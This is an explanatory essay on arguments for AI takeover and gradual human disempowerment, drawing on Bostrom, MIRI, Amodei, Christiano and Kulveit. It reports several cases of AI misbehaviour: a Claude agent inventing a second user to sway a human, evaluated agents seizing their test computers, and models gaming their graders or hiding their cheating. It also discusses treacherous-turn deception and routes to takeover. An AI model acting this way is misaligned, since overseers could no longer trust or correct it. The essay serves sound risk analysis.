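The thesis implies that we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and then do it. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think anyone who fully grasps a moral truth has a motive to act on it. Bostrom and those who agree with him can grant that the machine would find the moral truths and still ask why knowing them would change its final goal. MIRI similarly argues that an AI system can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values.

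The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It allows for both a benevolent superintelligence and one that makes paperclips, and it gives no reason to expect one over the other. It assumes only that high intelligence does not by itself produce human values. It assumes nothing about control, and it applies equally to slow and fast intelligence explosions.

### Why most goals favour power

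The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same means. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do better with more computers, and neither could keep pursuing its goal if someone switched it off.

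MIRI uses words such as "want" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a specific long-term outcome. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which steers every game towards a win and changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it, but has no feelings about winning. If such a system had the task of moving a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way would be an obstacle in the same sense as a wall, and so would a person about to shut the system down or give it a different goal.

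This step makes human control a source of conflict, because the people who can still interfere are the most likely to become obstacles. The step also depends on the system pursuing an open-ended goal over a long time. A system that had to finish one report by Friday, on a small budget, would gain little from a takeover. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* accepts that developers could define some goals that produce very constrained behaviour, but doubts that such systems would be valuable. MIRI expects companies to build less constrained systems, because customers will pay for systems that complete long and difficult projects despite setbacks.

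AI Impacts adds that partly goal-directed systems may become more strongly goal-directed over time. According to an argument from decision theory, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it had at the start. It would do better by its own standards if its preferences were consistent, so a system that can revise itself has a reason to make them consistent.

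Having a reason to seek power does not always lead to an attempt. An ambitious office worker might get more done as a dictator, but does not plan a coup because it would fail. A fast intelligence explosion raises the odds of success without changing the incentive. MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that programs playing the board game Go went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year. Amodei rejects much of the wider argument, but he thinks the AI systems he calls a "country of geniuses" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to.

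### Training rewards behaviour

Giving the system the right goal could avoid the conflict, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to do this. MIRI describes modern AI systems as grown rather than designed. Developers score what a vast network of numbers produces, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers do not write the system's goals as lines of code.

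Training scores behaviour, so it can't distinguish between two systems that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose one system aims to help its users and another aims to win their approval. Both get the same score as long as users approve only of real help. They start to behave differently once users can't tell help from flattery, which becomes more likely as the work gets harder to check.

Researchers divide the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment, which means getting that goal, or any particular goal, into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty and illustrates it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes led reliably to good nutrition until people learned to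 make junk food, and people still have them now that they no longer do so.

Unlike evolution, developers can choose the training data, examine the network's inner workings and start again if they dislike the result. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the two are alike in the relevant respect, because both find simple solutions that work and build on them, whatever a designer intended.

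*The problem* (2025), a version of MIRI's statement on the forum LessWrong, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it could bring about would be incompatible with human life. Not knowing its goal is therefore no reason to call good and bad outcomes equally likely. This argument would be decisive if training picked a goal at random from all possible ones, but it doesn't, and we cannot learn from a count of possible goals which ones training on human writing and human judgements tends to produce. Amodei later objected to the argument on this point.

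Testing may not reveal that a system has the wrong goal, because a system that understood its situation would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. MIRI compares pre-release tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to judge whether they would abuse great power. It also warns that training a system to avoid suspicious-looking thoughts may only teach it to hide them.

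A fast intelligence explosion affects how far later systems move from the conditions in which the first automated researcher was trained, but not whether that researcher has the right aims, because its training comes before the explosion. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes this shift to be the core of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, which it considers much weaker than they claim. Developers train AI agents on tasks that are easy to grade and in settings where a failure cannot be disastrous. The agents then improve themselves and acquire options they never had in training, so their earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces the idea to online essays written mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which rapid self-improvement warps the values programmers put in beyond recognition.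 Those essays predate the language models to which the book applies the idea.

### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and correcting the fault. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this stops working once an AI system could defeat every attempt to restrain it. People can study and retrain a misbehaving system before that point, but they may never get the chance afterwards. The first system past that point would also differ in the most important respect from every system its developers had tested, because none of those could have defeated them. MIRI calls this the "first critical try". Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't retrieve to fix a fault.

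A fast intelligence explosion strengthens this step more than any other. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI systems doing AI research would make progress ten times as fast, then by the end of a six-month safety study, the newest systems would be ahead of the ones it examined by five years of progress at the ordinary pace. AI systems could speed up the safety work too, but people would have to trust their results before the study had established whether such systems are trustworthy.

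Some people expect a smaller disaster to alert everyone in time to prevent an AI takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to being able to destroy the planet would not destroy a tenth of it, just as apes a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. They also expect people to get used to minor escape attempts, so that each slightly more competent one seems unremarkable.

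Even a slow explosion would include a first system capable of taking over, but it would allow far more practice beforehand. If AI systems about as good as human experts existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones, they could do much of the research on how to align their successors, and governments would have time to learn from smaller failures. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* predicts no single moment at which human-level AI arrives, and no clear gap between automated AI research and the wide use of powerful agents. That would make a sudden leap into unknown conditions less likely, but there may also be no period in which automated researchers can solve the safety problem before anyone deploys the dangerous systems.

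Amodei now shares the concern about time. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", he argued that being able to slow AI progress deliberately would let safety research catch up, as Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* reports.

### Death as a side effect

In these scenarios, a superintelligence with an open-ended goal would have uses for the energy, land and matter that people depend on. Asterisk quotes a much-repeated line: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Nobody in this tradition supposes that the machine would hate people. But people would also be a continuing risk to it, if only because they might build a rival.

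Extinction requires a stronger assumption about the system's values than takeover does. The system must give human survival no weight, or so little that it always prefers other uses of the Earth. The Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a system that could collect energy in space might spare the planet and lose almost none of the energy available to it. It would still need a reason to spare the planet, and there is none in the earlier steps. But even slight concern for people would be enough, which makes human survival easier to imagine than continued human control.

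People might also survive for a time because they are useful. A system that seized power early would need people to run power stations and chip factories until it had robots to do the work. The darker ending of *AI 2027* also includes this delay. Faster progress in robotics would shorten this delay.

Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who also expects a serious risk of takeover, distinguishes human deaths from the loss of human control. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after, because they could not keep the environment habitable. In lectures that appear in full in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived.

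### Amodei's objection and the replies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei restated the pessimists' argument that a model trained on a huge variety of tasks will learn that gaining power helps with many of them, and will generalise that lesson to the real world. He objected that people mistake this vague argument about incentives for proof. In his experience, people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat theories about AI turn out wrong.

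He mainly disputed what he saw as a hidden assumption, that a model pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and chooses whatever means best achieve it. He wrote that real models are far more psychologically complex. They first learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and so inherit many humanlike motives and "personas", or characters. He believes later training selects among these characters more than it creates a new goal. It can also teach a model how to go about a task, so the model doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

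An Anthropic experiment gives this picture some support. Researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had taken on the character of a bad person. When the researchers instead told it that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments, it did not go on to behave badly in other ways. A theory of personas explains this better than a theory of one fixed goal, but it is not reassuring that one line of instructions could change a model's character so much.

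Amodei denies that first principles make disaster probable, but he has a more moderate worry. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours for many reasons, and that as they become able to work on longer tasks, some of those behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve to die for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to eliminate the other players. It might also just have a power-hungry personality. None of this requires a general law that intelligent systems seek power.

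Yudkowsky answered that the number of goals has no bearing on the argument. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes his reply, which describes a machine that values paperclips, staples and giant mechanical clocks. One can write its preferences as

*U* = 2*p* + 3*s* + 1000*c*,

where *p*, *s* and *c* are the expected numbers of each. More energy and materials allow more of all three, so they increase *U* whatever the weights, and a hundred further terms of the same sort would change nothing. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain.

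The reply answers only the part of the objection about the word "single". The system would behave very differently if one of the added terms represented people's welfare and was strong enough to restrain the others. A system that inherits human motives is more likely to have such a term than one with an arbitrary goal, but it is also more likely to inherit ambition and resentment.

Mowshowitz argued instead that this complexity will not last. He thinks a model's motives are complex because the model is limited, and that a sufficiently advanced system would overcome those limits and act close to optimally, as human experts do within their own field. He added that power is useful to a system with almost any mixture of goals, and especially to one that is unsure what its final goal will be. Observations of today's models can't refute a prediction about much more capable ones. But Mowshowitz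 is also extrapolating, and what counts as optimal depends on what a system values, so greater competence would make a kind system better at being kind.

MIRI's defenders also deny claiming that AI takeover is inevitable. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the institute, called that claim a strawman in a discussion with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. MIRI's own text supports him, since in it MIRI expects that safe methods exist in principle and makes its forecast conditional on what governments do. Stewart's deeper complaint, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that Amodei puts the burden of proof on critics. Amodei asks them for strong evidence of danger before he would support drastic limits. Stewart thinks developers should first have to show that their project will not destroy the world, so the two could disagree about whether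 to continue even if they agreed on every probability.

### Christiano's warning and the division among researchers

Few researchers are as confident as MIRI, but many take the danger seriously. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI describes as the three most cited living AI scientists, all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People could sign it without accepting the five steps. Hinton's estimates of the risk have ranged from 10 percent within twenty years to more than 50 percent with no date given.

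One reason for the spread in estimates is that the probabilities of the five steps multiply. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 33 percent overall. Reaching 90 percent requires an average of about 98 percent per step. The calculation can also understate the risk of disaster, because it counts only one route, and Amodei's list of strange behaviours contains several others.

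Christiano's warning carries particular weight because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's ratings that made modern chatbots possible. He later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. On 9 November, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said he saw a "high risk" of AI taking over within three years, according to Field. He meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that even the American president would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military.

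Christiano's argument rests on how models are trained, not on the paperclip scenario or a count of possible goals. Training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is not the same as helping anyone. Field reports that the researchers called human feedback a temporary "band-aid", because models learn to game the people who grade them. When developers penalise cheating, the model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, according to Christiano and Wiblin. A system that pursues high scores has a motive to interfere with whoever sets them, and that motive would become more dangerous as the system became more capable. Christiano thought recent incidents already resembled an early stage of a takeover attempt. In one of them, a Claude agent invented a second user to win over a human who stood in its way.

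This is the older argument's step about training, but it specifies which wrong goal is likely, and evidence can bear on it more directly. The step from cheating on a task to overthrowing governments remains a forecast. The case that Christiano and Wiblin discuss most fully involved agents under test at OpenAI that took over the computers running their evaluation. Those agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over anything larger.

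His estimates are also more moderate than the headline suggests. He said that no model or comparable past event could supply a probability, so any figure is a personal opinion. He thought the chance of takeover would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, which he hoped they would not do. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A 15 percent chance of such a loss is high by any ordinary safety standard, so "high risk" does not necessarily mean that he had come to think takeover likely.

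Speed is central to Christiano's concern. Infobae reported that in two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 percent to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) recounts that in his second lecture he pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He told Dwarkesh Patel that during a rapid explosion, people would quite likely lose the ability to control the systems at some point. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as worrying that existing risk assessment methods might not reveal the problem in time.

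Some sceptics, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, reject the idea of intelligence behind takeover scenarios. Pinker argues that these scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extended indefinitely from animals through humans to machines. He thinks any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026) replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and that further gains of the same kind will at some point pass the human level. This answers Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a quantity better than it answers his point about experiments. A system that had to run slow experiments before it could build new weapons or robots would give people more time to notice and respond.

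### What evidence would change the argument

Good behaviour in tests does little to weaken the argument that AI will take over, because a system waiting for its chance would also behave well. A method of reading a model's aims from its internal workings would weaken the argument much more, especially if researchers used it to correctly predict how stronger models would act in new situations. It would also help if models trained intensively on long projects still accepted correction when they could easily avoid it and saw no sign that anyone was watching. Amodei's objection would be stronger if humanlike motives, including concern for people, survived this kind of training as models became more capable. Several years of AI at the level of human experts, without a leap beyond it, would weaken the single-attempt step but not the doubts about training.

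The case would be stronger if those motives faded as models became more capable, and models pursued one measurable target more consistently. Christiano's account of training would gain support if studies repeatedly found that models learn to hide their cheating when penalized for it, or if models cooperated to deceive their overseers without being asked. The strongest evidence for the single-attempt step would be a safety method that worked well on one generation of models and failed without warning on the next, especially if companies were already replacing each generation before anyone had finished studying it.

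## The loss of human relevance without a takeover

People could lose their influence gradually without a takeover, which would require AI systems to defy their owners. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this would happen if AI became a better substitute for people in almost everything that economies, states and cultures now need them for. It also argues that the loss could become permanent, or even end in extinction, without any AI system seeking power.

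Human relevance can be economic, political or personal. People are economically relevant if others will pay for their work, and politically relevant if those who govern have to take account of them. Personal relevance is a sense of purpose, the feeling that one's efforts make a difference. A person can have one kind without the others. A pensioner may have a vote but no job, and an engineer in a dictatorship may have a good salary but no political voice. Kulveit and colleagues think, however, that across a whole society, political relevance depends on economic relevance much more than most people realise.

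### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that modern institutions serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without people. A coffee shop, for example, can serve its customers well even if nobody in the supply chain cares about them. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work to earn money, and the shop tries to please its customers because they have money to spend, most of it from their own work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent.

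A government likewise needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a custom or belief needs people to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think that because no society has ever been without this dependence, we overlook how much it protects us.

Many separate decisions to use AI, each of them sensible, could end the dependence. A firm whose managers approve every order may lose business to one whose AI places orders at once. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave the example of surgery in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, released in January 2026. He said putting a human surgeon in charge of an operation would eventually look like letting a child do it on Take Your Kid to Work Day. Everyone involved might prefer a human surgeon and still be unable to justify the risk.

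In both examples the AI is aligned with its user, making money for the firm in one and keeping the patient alive in the other. Better alignment would only make people more willing to hand over the next task. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. No central authority protects that capacity, so people could lose it through millions of local decisions without anyone deciding to give it up.

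### A shrinking share of a growing economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the economic part of the argument a precise form. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, including physical work through machines. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

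*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is the human labour that goes into it, *Q* is the computing power that goes into it, and *α* is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour.

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless more of that work gets done or its price keeps rising. Producing energy is a likely example. If people alone did this work while the rest of the economy expanded, it would become scarcer and more expensive until it was worth using computing power to do it. Machines therefore end up doing at least part of all bottleneck work. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may still be done only by people, because growth doesn't depend on it.

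In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the output of the whole economy becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*).

Before AGI, people and machines make each other more productive, as a carpenter and a saw do, but afterwards their contributions simply add up. Workers then earn the value of the computing power they save, which doesn't grow as machines multiply. Their share of output is *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is all the computing power in the economy and *H* is the computing power it would take to replace every human worker. This share approaches zero as *Q* grows.

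Suppose human work is worth 60 units a year and machines produce another 40, which is close to the present American split between labour and capital. Human work stays worth 60, while machine output doubles every year.

| Year | Human work | Machine output | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| 3 | 60 | 320 | 16% |
| 5 | 60 | 1,280 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 60 | 40,960 | 0.15% |

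Total pay has not fallen, but after ten years human work accounts for only about 1/680 of economic output. If everyone stopped working, output would fall by less than it had grown the day before.

On Restrepo's own figures, the decline seems far from starting in earnest. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On the lowest estimate for the brain, computing power would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion people. The comparison is very rough, and with better algorithms, computers could replace a worker using far less computing power than a brain seems to use. Restrepo also cites a long-run ceiling of 10⁵⁴ operations a second, compared with which the combined computing power of all human brains would be negligible.

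### Whether pay would hold up

Restrepo argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to their old methods, they would produce as much as they used to. An efficient economy would get at least that much from them if they stayed, and a competitive market pays workers what they contribute.

The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would also need land and energy, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident and distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI operations push up the price of land, energy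 and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich.

Total wages can also hold up while many people lose their livelihoods. If computing power is the limiting factor, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually, which gives workers time to move to others. If algorithms are the limiting factor, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers whose last remaining task becomes automatable take an immediate pay cut, while those whose work cannot yet be automated may earn a large premium.

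Economists often reply to fears of mass unemployment with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from operating. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, an essay from February 2026, Kulveit accepted the principle but pointed out that an AI system with too much typing to do can start another copy of itself. A human typist then can't charge more than the copy costs. Kulveit thought this was consistent with pay at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, at which point employing someone would not be worth the trouble.

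Restrepo's model shows how workers could earn low money wages without being poor, since cheap machines would also lower the price of most of what they buy. The two accounts differ most over land and other things that computing power can't readily make cheaper, and over the cost of dealing with slow and unreliable human employees, which Restrepo leaves out.

Some work might never be worth automating. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with one essential physical task that machines cannot do at any price. Under a standard assumption about how physical and mental work combine, workers keep a fixed share of output however much computing power grows. If physical work has a weight of 30 percent in production, they keep 30 percent. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking instead. If an economy uses AI labour faster than people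 can verify the results, the paper argues, it will fill up with work that looks valuable but does damage. Either bottleneck would keep people economically relevant, but only while machines could not do the physical task or the checking.

### States that no longer need their citizens

The link between economic usefulness and political voice is the most important step in the argument, because a poor person with political power can vote for a larger share of the wealth. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries mainly because they needed them, and that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed". States that needed skilled workers paid for schools, and states that needed willing soldiers had a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy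 two generations later by investing in education.

Oil-rich countries show what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. A government with large oil revenues can buy the loyalty of its army and elite without taxing the rest of the population, which gives it less reason to listen to the public. Profits from AI could have the same effect in every country. The historical evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. No country has yet shown whether democratic habits can survive when the state does not need its citizens at all.

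Citizens would also find it harder to resist. An automated army might have nobody left to refuse an illegal order, a worry Davidson and colleagues also raise about coups. A general strike would have little force if machines did all the essential work, and better surveillance could help the police stop a protest before it starts. If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, people might need an AI system to tell them what their rights were.

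*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how votes could come to matter less even if elections continue. Officials bypass human deliberation because it is slow. People who no longer take part in decisions lose the expertise and standing to challenge them, which makes it seem reasonable to bypass human deliberation again. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority but can't use them to change much.

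Duvenaud added that citizens without jobs might become a nuisance to the state. If they all lived on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, a group could get richer only by campaigning for a bigger payment. Politics would become a full-time contest with very high stakes, and governments would have a reason to limit these groups' influence over them.

### Culture without human carriers

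Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas, customs and works of art that compete to spread. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit human weaknesses, but until now all have needed human hosts. This has limited the damage, since a custom that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. Duvenaud gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. A crusade and the Inquisition destroyed them, but few sects with such beliefs could have lasted long anyway.

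AI systems can create cultural material, pass it on and learn from it, so ideas could spread among them even if they were of no use to people. Kulveit and colleagues see an early case in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but its behaviour spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

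Human culture might flourish even as it lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. Human values might change in the process without anyone choosing it. The more immediate loss would be people's ability to steer a culture made up mostly of exchanges between machines.

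People already hand some personal judgements to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for cases where the AI might distort users' beliefs, make value judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages and when to send them. A few later expressed regret at sending what Claude had written, in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

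Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations that users had chosen to rate. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise. Users rated these exchanges more favourably than average. This supports one part of the gradual argument, because a company that trains its models to win approval would have a reason to produce more of them. The study is weak evidence for the rest of the argument because it measured the potential for harm to individuals in single conversations. Such harm, from bad romantic advice for example, need not reduce a person's influence over society.

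### How a loss in one system spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy part of society may not protect the others, because influence between systems can work in either direction. Voters can use the state to regulate companies, but companies can also use their profits to lobby the state and shape public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. As more wealth came from AI, the companies that earned it would have more to spend on removing the remaining limits.

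Using one social system to correct another can also overload the first. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, they depend entirely on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state no longer depends on their taxes. If the state then protects people from manipulative AI content, it also gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help with both problems but would make the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes voters' opinions.

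Kulveit has complained that discussions of the problem tend to go in circles because experts in each field count on a system outside their own to solve it. Economists assume that governments will redistribute the gains, and political scientists assume that democratic culture will keep governments honest. Each answer is reasonable when the other systems are sound, but the falling need for people would weaken all of them at the same time.

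### How much depends on an explosion

The loss of human relevance does not require an intelligence explosion. Kulveit and colleagues assume only that AI keeps improving until it can replace people in almost every role. In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode even if AI also takes over scientific research. If computing power grows at a steady rate *g*, output eventually grows at the rate *g*(1 + 1/*β*), where *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This is faster than growth without automated science, but still steady.

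An explosion would mainly speed up the loss of human relevance. Suppose machine output in the earlier illustration grew by 10 percent a year, the lower of the growth rates Amodei suggested for the whole economy, instead of doubling. The human share would still fall to 0.15 percent, but it would take about 73 years. Americans would hold about eighteen presidential elections in that time, compared with two or three in the fast version. They would have far more opportunities to change course, though each year's loss would be easier to ignore.

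A very fast explosion might also make the gradual argument irrelevant, because a takeover or a coup could come first. Kulveit accepts this. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thought a mixture was most likely, in which people slowly lose their connection to the army and the rest of the state, and someone then seizes power quickly because there is little to stop them. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, he puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. That figure is his personal judgement and does not come from any model in the gradual disempowerment literature.

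These forecasts depend heavily on the claim that disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change the rules, and the main objections to the gradual argument are proposals for how they could continue to do so.

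### Living from capital

People who can't sell their work could live off what they own. In the illustration, a 1 percent tax on output in the tenth year would raise about 410 units, nearly seven times people's total earnings from work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) proposes giving displaced workers a small share of AI's rising output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. An economy like this could clearly afford to keep everyone in comfort.

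Whether ownership would protect people depends on who could enforce their claims. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit observed that ownership is often just a row in a database run by a state or a company, and that it lasts only while someone powerful is willing to enforce it. Communist and colonial governments took property from people who legally owned it. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to industrialists.

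Another essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that existing owners will become more entrenched because they will be able to buy labour without needing anyone's cooperation. This fits badly with the example of the aristocracy. If the essay is right, some people will stay relevant and the danger is extreme inequality. On Kulveit's view, AI systems may eventually make all the decisions even for the owners, and control the force that protects their property. People with no capital have reason to worry in both cases, and a tax or public fund would have to be in place while voters could still insist on it.

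### Votes and resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks the gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but neglect feedback that would slow it down. Past waves of automation provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. AI now threatens many highly skilled professionals too, and they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

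Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social insurance, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so each might adopt AI in a different way and at a different speed. A country that went too far could then serve as a warning to others.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that kept people in important roles might grow more slowly and field weaker armies than those that did not, and that the competitive pressure to replace people too would increase with the gap. Jedlička's examples do not fully answer this, since the Luddites lost and Britain mechanised. But British workers later won the vote, shorter hours and the right to strike, largely because factories needed them. Resistance to AI is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers and governments still need the people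 resisting.

Some critics argued in 2026 that this account is too optimistic about present institutions. Kulveit and colleagues call these institutions "fairly aligned" with people but offer little evidence. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists have disputed how often the two sides disagree. If the critics are right, institutions may already be too weak to notice and correct a loss of human relevance.

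This criticism undermines the hope that voters will protect themselves more than it undermines the theory of gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud himself said that popular control over governments is already weak. If ordinary Americans have lived fairly well without getting their way in politics, that may be because the country needed their work, and AI would remove that need.

### Aligned advisers

Duvenaud considers aligned AI advisers the best reason for hope. A trustworthy adviser could warn people when a new law would weaken their rights, explain how to vote in their long-term interest and help them negotiate with others. Powerful AI would then strengthen human institutions as well as the forces that undermine them, and he does not claim to know which effect would be greater.

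He gave two reasons why advisers might not be enough. People may see a disaster coming and still be unable to coordinate to prevent it, as before the First World War. And those in power might not allow everyone to have a fully loyal adviser. Nearly everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help terrorists build bombs. A government could also make AI refuse to help people organise an effective protest, and keep the unrestricted systems for itself.

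Many alignment researchers suggest leaving the problem to future AI, because they think an aligned superintelligence will solve it and that without one we are doomed anyway. Kulveit asks who such a system would be aligned with. A company or a government will probably build it, and by then weaker AI systems will already have changed what that company or government wants and how much it needs the public. The suggestion works best if each person has their own superintelligence, which would require a radical redistribution of power beforehand. Kulveit grants that better thinking might solve the problem. But people have little power if they can keep it only by doing whatever an AI system advises.

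### Purpose without usefulness

People might stay rich and keep their votes but still feel that nothing depended on them. Restrepo makes this point at the end of his economic analysis. Work has given people an income and the knowledge that others relied on them. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed."

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that purpose does not depend on being the best in the world at something, and that society needs to stop tying people's sense of worth to the economic value they produce. Most people already enjoy sports, music or games that others are far better at. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, and that people could still spend years on difficult projects of their own.

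Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the problem beyond paid work. It describes a "solved world", in which technology can do everything as well as it can possibly be done and society is well governed. Losing paid work is then only shallow redundancy, because people could fill their time with leisure. Redundancy becomes deep when leisure loses its practical point too. There is less reason to exercise if a pill keeps you just as fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into your brain. A robot might even be better at some of what parents do for their children. Amodei's examples hold up better under shallow redundancy than under deep redundancy.

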